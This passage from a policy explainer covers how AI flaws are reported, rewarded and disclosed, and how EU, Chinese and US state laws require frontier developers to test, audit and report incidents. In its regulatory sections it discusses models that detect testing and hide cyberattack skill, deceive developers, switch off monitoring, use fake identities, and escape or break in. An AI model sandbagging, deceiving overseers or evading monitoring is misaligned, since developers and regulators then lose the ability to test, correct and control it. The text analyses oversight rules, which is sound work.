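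The idea was tried at DEF CON in August 2024. Sean McGregor and colleagues reported that 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's own safety programme paid hackers who showed that the model's documentation needed changing. For some model flaws, a better warning may be the only short-term fix. Because the Allen Institute took part willingly, the trial is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an unwelcome report it had not invited.

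### Twelve ways to report a flaw

For now, outsiders who find a flaw face unrelated reporting forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. Nine have some way to make a flaw public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The table shows how six of them differ.

| Where the report goes | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
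|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through the bounty platform HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. From the survey and the consultations they drew five problems:

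- *Finding the right place.* Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT.
- *Knowing what counts.* Some systems take only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents. They also classify harms differently, so a report for one is hard to reuse for another.
- *Giving the right details.* Developers need the model's version, whether the reporter used the website, another company's product or a direct connection, and sometimes the country. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.
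- *Reaching everyone affected.* Recipients seldom share reports, and they have no common machine-readable format for doing so.
- *Handling illegal material.* Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who wants to report the model that made them. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance on this.

The experts disagreed about how much a flaw report form should ask for. Those who report flaws wanted short forms, because long ones discourage them, while those who receive the reports wanted more information, because otherwise they can't reproduce the flaw.

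### One report, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed their own system, FLARE-AI, to give both groups what they want. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the fields that apply to their case.

She starts with three yes-or-no questions. She answers that the flaw hasn't caused harm yet as far as she knows, that someone with bad intentions probably couldn't use it, and that it doesn't involve sexual material about children. If she had answered yes to the last question, the software would have stopped the report and directed her to the proper authorities. Her answers make this a hazard report, so she skips the questions about attackers.

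She names both chatbots, their versions and the website she used. She describes the error, includes her prompts and counts, and marks the harm as physical. She can rate its severity separately for one person and for society. Longpre and colleagues separated the two because a small error can matter a great deal when millions of people encounter it. She also says she plans to publish in 90 days. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only two of the 12 existing systems collect it.

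The software turns her answers into a file that other programs can read. Because she named two products, it suggests sending the report to both developers, along with any databases that accept hazard reports. It then sends the report to the recipients she chooses, by email or a direct connection. She could also download the file and send it herself. If she later learned that a patient had taken the wrong dose, she would change her answer to the first question, and the report would become an incident report.

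This saves her from filling in several forms, and the second company learns of the flaw even if the first would never have passed it on. It doesn't oblige either company to reply. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped to remove confusing terms. But Longpre and colleagues have yet to show that the system leads to more reports or quicker handling, and most of the experts they consulted were from North America and Europe. Easier reporting could also flood recipients with near-duplicates, as some of the security researchers warned, so recipients would need software to group similar reports.

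### Incident databases

Reports in a public database can help people who have no contact with the developer. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database takes reports from users and sorts them by security, ethics and performance. The OECD monitors incidents and hazards.

A hospital choosing a transcription system could search these collections for earlier failures. It should not use them to compare error rates, because a famous company's failures get more news coverage and nobody records how many times each system worked. The collections are more useful for showing what kinds of failure happen, which is enough to help testers improve a test suite. Cattell and colleagues add that neither the AI Incident Database nor the AI Vulnerability Database coordinates disclosure or gives developers a way to rebut an entry.

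### What bounties pay for

Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies whose products depend on AI. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and those policies treated security problems much more favorably than bad answers.

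| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the companies' reasons make the pattern believable. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Amazon saw no clear security impact in invented facts. Meta excluded behaviour that testers can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded problems that it can't fix directly.

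A bounty needs rules that let staff decide quickly whether to pay, and if "the model was wrong" were enough, anyone could claim money with little effort. But the resulting rules reward people for looking where the public is hurt less often. Piao and colleagues matched the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving 47 of the companies and found that most concerned content safety. The pharmacist would probably earn nothing for her report. She might be paid if a company offered bounties for patterns, such as an error rate above a stated level on a type of question that many users ask.

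A few developers also reward reports of problems other than security flaws. Google has a separate programme for abuse, and Anthropic has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, including those of Claude Fable 5. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, nine paid more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities, and four paid less.

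### The case for a safe harbour

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards often has to break its terms of service. The company could then close the researcher's account or even sue. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers called on AI developers to promise both kinds of protection, arguing that fear of suspension was discouraging independent safety research.

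Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of the 48 that mention AI contain some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the other 120. About 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample, therefore have such a clause. The clauses may also cover less than a researcher needs. A promise about security research might not protect someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist jokes to measure how often it does. One policy with rules for AI testing prohibits anything that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious researcher could take to include most red-teaming.

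HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It applies only to companies that adopt it, which agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. American copyright law has exemptions for some security research, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one for research on generative AI. It found that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the platforms' control of accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

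Companies can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. They can limit the promise to people who avoid other users' data, stop once they have shown the flaw, and report it promptly. An attacker would gain little from a promise with those conditions.

### Whether to publish

The sixth premise of the argument for disclosing flaws is that disclosure prevents more harm than it enables. The case for withholding detail is that a person who reads how to get past a safeguard can do it the same day, while the developer may need weeks to respond. Some attacks also work on several companies' models, so a careful explanation of one could endanger them all.

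Keeping a flaw secret can also cause harm, because deployers go on using the product without knowing that they should switch off a feature or check its answers, and attackers may find the flaw by themselves. Secrecy also takes pressure off the company to fix the flaw. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that software companies released patches considerably faster once a vulnerability had become public.

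A rough calculation shows when that last point matters. Suppose everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret for D days while the developer works on a fix, and on each day attackers have a chance r of discovering it independently. The expected share of those days on which attackers already know is

1 − (1 − e⁻ʳᴰ) / (rD).

If a flaw is kept secret for 90 days and attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, they will on average be able to use it for about 4% of that time. Publishing at once would let them use it for all 90 days, so secrecy does less harm unless the news would help deployers avoid more than 96% of the damage. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, the share rises to 34%, and publication does less harm if deployers can avoid more than 66% of the damage. The share also rises if no fix appears, reaching 39% after three years at a daily chance of 0.1%. The calculation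 assumes that a fix takes equally long either way, which understates the case for publication if Arora and colleagues are right that disclosure speeds up fixes.

None of this applies to the pharmacist's flaw, because it does harm without anyone exploiting it. Patients get wrong doses whether or not the public knows, and a criminal gains almost nothing from reading about it. The same is true of most invented facts, flattery and unequal error rates. The main reason to delay disclosing such flaws is to check that the report is right, which takes days or weeks. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and ways of hijacking an agent.

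### PHP2Shell

A flaw in PHP, which runs some 70% of websites, showed in October 2026 that bad timing can cause harm. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in the language in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. But the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said the project knew about one of the flaws in 2024 and could not agree on a fix, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

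In 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. It built a working attack with the help of AI, then asked a PHP security engineer for an urgent meeting (Barnes, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, 2026). The attack used two related flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, they let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that one flaw occurred when a request ran out of memory at an unlucky point. PHP could then keep half-prepared data and use it as if it were sound.

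The maintainers prepared patches under embargo, but the flaws leaked one day before the planned disclosure (Poireault (2026), *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the Foundation also accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo. By the time the patches came out on 21 October, several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws (their accounts are in Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*).

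Attacks may have begun before the leak. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Either word had already spread beyond the people who were supposed to know, or someone had found a flaw independently. After the patches came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that they had it.

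Nine days after the patches, Whittaker wrote that websites had largely avoided mass hacks. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Operators may have patched in time, or the attack may have been harder to use than people feared. Either way, the leak seems to have done less damage than many expected. The two years of delay look like a worse mistake than the leak, because a quiet fix in 2024 would have left nothing to leak. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because October's fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

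Developers of AI models could make the same mistake with a flaw that looks harmless today. The two holes in ChatGPT Agent seemed useless to attackers until testers combined them with another attack. But the comparison with PHP fails in other ways. Many operators had to install the PHP patch themselves, whereas OpenAI could change ChatGPT Agent for everyone within a business day, so a hosted model may need a much shorter embargo. Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix than the PHP flaw, because people can keep using old copies and a new version may only make the failure rarer. PHP2Shell also needed an attacker, so it is no reason to keep quiet about a model that gives wrong doses, which can hurt people without any attacker.

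### Compromises

The usual compromise is to delay publication and give the developer a deadline for a patch, but that makes little sense if nobody knows how to write one. For model flaws, a better deadline would require the developer to fix the flaw, limit the product or warn its customers. The reporter and developer could agree to publish sooner if attacks begin.

They can also give different people different amounts of detail. The public could learn what goes wrong, how often and in which versions, while deployers who need to test their own filters get sample prompts and the developer gets everything. FLARE-AI's design allows for this, giving developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. For illegal images, child-safety groups similarly suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and a report without it to everyone else who needs to know about the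 flaw.

Some reports can stay confidential permanently, such as one that contains a recipe for a pathogen that a model provided. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI its detailed findings on biological safeguards privately, and OpenAI made repairs. But if a developer doesn't act, deployers remain exposed and have no way of finding out, so a reporter who agrees not to reveal the method should keep the right to say publicly that the flaw exists.

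## Duties to test, audit and report to regulators

A company can ignore an outsider who reports a flaw more easily than it can ignore a regulator. By January 2027 the European Union, China and three American states will have rules in force on what AI developers must test, publish or report.

The American laws deal with catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*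 at first differed more from California's law, but the state rewrote it before it took effect, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). New York and Illinois now use California's definition of catastrophic risk (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three laws covers smaller harms, such as a toy telling a child how to light a match or transcription software inventing a dose.

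| Rule | Whom it binds | Who receives the information | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
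| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public | The internet regulator | November 2025 | Suspension of the service, under separate rules |

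For a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, while California's is $1 million, less than an hour's revenue. California can penalise only developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer of a frontier model has to report incidents but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

### Testing in Europe and China

The EU has the broadest duty to test. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, which is presumed above a computing threshold one-tenth of the American one. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

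In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the details. Developers may sign it or show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the time it releases a model, it normally has to send the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so an official can check whether the model's answers support the reported score. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart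 from any that national security law requires, and the public gets a summary at most.

The developer must also have qualified outsiders test the model. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. Because auditors are scarce, developers may often use the second exception. They must explain in the model report why no outsider took part.

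For the first year the AI Office could do little more than encourage compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, so a fine is likely to take months at least. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

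China specifies the test in much more detail. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service. The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is officially voluntary, but companies use it for this assessment. It lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and, for uses such as medical information, inaccurate answers.

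The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On separate question banks that test refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything.

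Under a single pass rate, a model can pass while failing completely on one risk. The standard allows as few as 20 questions on some of the 31 risks, including inaccurate content. If 20 of 2,000 questions cover a risk, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong and everything else right would score 99%, far above the pass mark.

The company also writes its own questions, so it could train the model on them and learn little about how the model responds to other wordings. Because many of the questions concern politics, a high score partly measures how closely the model follows the government's line.

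Still, a Chinese company can't choose its own pass mark, whereas European and American developers in effect do. Those developers can change their tests as soon as a new failure appears, but this makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies' results. A fixed test seems better for questions with an agreed right answer, such as the correct range for a blood test. There is no agreed test for whether a model is deceiving its developer, so writing one into law would be premature.

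### Published frameworks

California's law requires a large frontier developer (one above the revenue threshold) to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, but doesn't prescribe any test. The subjects include the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, its protection against theft of the model, and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year.

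Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outsiders took part. In California and New York, a system card that contains this information is enough (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare developers.

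California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, and the attorney general could now take that kind of accusation to court.

However, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches each subject but sets no minimum standard for the approach, so a developer can reduce its risk of breaking a promise by promising very little. It can also weaken a promise later, although it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

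Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. A later California Legislature analysis lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed protections for contractors who report wrongdoing, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state confidentially, normally every three months.

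### Incident reports

All three states require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The definition covers death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The EU instead bases its definition on the kind of harm.

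| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
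| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code: death | 10 days |
| EU code: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find on a Monday that a model has switched off part of its monitoring. By Wednesday they have good reason to think it deceived them, and two weeks later they finish investigating and are certain. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on Saturday of the first week. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and so had 15 days from then to report it. The earlier report will contain less, but the developer can add to it later.

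California's definition would miss some alarming events. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the breach as a critical safety incident only if its models had deceived the company to get round its controls and had materially raised catastrophic risk. A model might escape from a badly sealed environment without deceiving anyone. The theft of a whole model would count only if it led to death or injury, whereas under the EU code a serious theft is reportable whether or not anyone is hurt.

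The people who could learn most from the incident reports will rarely see them. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws, and New York does too, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first. State officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but a competitor still won't learn that its own model may have the same flaw. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by arguing that releasing a report could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That is a good reason to withhold a report while attackers can still exploit the flaw, but a weak one a year after the developer has fixed it.

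In California and Illinois, members of the public can use the same reporting channels as developers. Officials must review reports from developers, but they may choose whether to review those from the public.

### What an Illinois auditor must check

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it (Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*). It became law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

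The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, which contains the duties to follow the framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state and avoid false statements. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend any improvements. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

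Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff begin to use the model widely. The auditor could compare the date of the test with the date staff got access. If the test was three weeks late and the delay was material, the report would have to include the delay and the company's explanation. The auditor wouldn't have to rerun the test or judge whether the developer should have promised a better one.

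The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15. The auditor can check compliance with that duty only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must follow the framework. An auditor who finds an unreported incident in the company's records would therefore have to treat it as a failure of the framework.

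The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law has no provision on interviews. To protect secrets, the developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses whom to hire.

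Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and, as far as secrecy permits, describe what it removed and why. The state also gets the redacted copy, but a regulator would have no clear right to see the removed text to check whether it was a trade secret or just something embarrassing. The law also sets no deadline for completing an audit. Because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, the public may not see a useful report until late 2028 or 2029.

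Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley warns clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets companies keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Companies might respond by writing less down, which would leave auditors with less to check.

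### A model that deceives its testers

If a frontier model detects that it is being tested and hides its skill at cyberattacks, what regulators learn would depend on who notices and how.

| What happens | California | Illinois | EU, for a developer that follows the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't notice | Nothing | Nothing, unless an auditor finds that the company skipped a test it had promised | Outside evaluators or the AI Office may find it |
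| A test for deception catches it | A public summary, if the developer's risk assessment covers it | The same, and an auditor can compare the summary with the records | An account in the model report, with samples from the test |
| The model deceives its developer outside such a test, and nobody is hurt | A confidential report within 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | The same within 72 hours | An updated model report, if the developer's case for accepting the risk no longer holds |

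The EU rules are most useful before release. The code tells developers to design their tests so that deception by the model is less likely to spoil the results, and officials can look at samples of the model's behaviour instead of relying on a summary. If a model lies to its developer after release without causing serious harm, the lie is probably not a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because the definition of that term requires harm. California and Illinois would get a report of the lie only if the developer agreed that catastrophic risk had increased.

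The American clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception, because otherwise developers would have to report every successful test of this kind. The exclusion wouldn't cover deception of the developer during a test of the model's mathematical ability, for example. New York's law contains the same exclusion (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

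The clause also covers only deception of the developer. A model that fooled an outside tester such as Apollo Research, but not its developer, might fall outside it. Claude Mythos 5's fake identities probably wouldn't count under the American laws either, because the model used them on a software maintainer with no connection to Anthropic.

Employees may be the people most likely to expose a flaw that a developer has noticed and kept quiet about. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who discovered the concealment by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

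### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would replace much of this with a national system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

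The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a published framework and an annual audit like that in Illinois. The auditor would have a right to talk to staff and examine systems as well as read documents. Counting spending brings in some companies whose sales are too small for the states' rules to cover them. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would avoid the audit but would have to report incidents within 72 hours.

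The bill also defines an incident more broadly. Any unauthorised access to a model's parameters or any loss of control would count, even if no one was killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have been reportable.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce. The verifier would assess the developer at least every six months and send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. If a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, the verifier could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which auditors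 who depend on clients' fees often lack.

The verifier would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If officials treated this as a comparison of expected values, a model worth $20 billion to society would be acceptable with a chance of up to

$20 billion / $1 trillion = 2%

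of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Many people would reject that, especially those who would gain little from the model and might die in the disaster. A different verifier could put the benefits at $100 billion and accept a 10% chance. The bill does more than the state laws by requiring someone to judge whether safeguards are adequate, but the standard is loose enough to justify very different decisions.

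A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the government within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend development or use of the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, or 90 days after a full written finding. The company could challenge the order, but violating it could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. For most other breaches the maximum would be $1 million per day, so a developer that was 100 days late with its framework could owe $100 million. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, however late the developer is.

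In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. The sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children, for example by regulating talking teddy bears.

OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. The part that would override state laws is likely to be harder to pass. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the idea a "non-starter" when an earlier draft circulated, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

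### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates.

According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed in December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

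These dates come a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois, and the accord includes Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. But the accord sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then does very little. The pledges are voluntary, so the likely consequences of missing a date are embarrassment and perhaps questions from officials.

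### Disclosure first, or binding standards

People who favour starting with disclosure argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reaches a similar conclusion, noting that acting too early could entrench bad rules while waiting too long could leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the basis for them, and the government gets the means to check.

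The checking is the weaker half so far. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. SB 53 gives the state a right to receive documents, but no right to test a model or send in an auditor. After doing the work, several of the report's contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including one to the state office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. The move to the state office may well help California use what it receives.

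In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for the government to set binding safety standards instead of letting companies write their own (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also called for compulsory independent audits and for a federal law that lets states add stricter rules. Its main evidence was the escapes and break-ins by AI models that summer.

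The coalition is right that the state laws let companies set their own standard, so an Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a poor framework. The coalition's proposal is less complete on what the binding standards should contain. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one answer in 2025, a bill to make government testing compulsory before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This would give the government first-hand evidence, but it would need tests that models couldn't recognise, which even the best-equipped laboratories don't reliably have.

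The group Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers competing verifiers to a single test fixed in law. Verifiers could improve their methods as models changed, and the government would hold them responsible for the results. However, they might compete by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage this, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its clients happy for years before anything exposed it.

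Companies and their allies in Congress worry mostly about cost and conflicting rules. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to spare small companies "unnecessary federal red tape" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Small companies have little to fear from current laws, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

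The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weak for now. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on these laws, thinks a developer already prepared for California and New York will need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. Where deadlines differ, a developer can follow the shortest and report within 72 hours in all three states. The complaint would become stronger if other states adopted incompatible definitions or demanded separate audits of the same model, since each audit would take up the time of the few people able to do it.

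## Whether disclosure leads to repair

The fifth premise of the argument for disclosure is that it leads to repair. The new laws on frontier models have not been in force long enough to show whether companies that disclose a flaw go on to fix it, so the better evidence comes from older cases. Three companies improved their face-analysis software after researchers published its error rates. But a New York City law on hiring software has produced few disclosures and little sign of repair.

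### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, for the paper Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. Each product guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and all did worst on darker-skinned women. In December the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. They published the names about seven weeks later, in February 2018.

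*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
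| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

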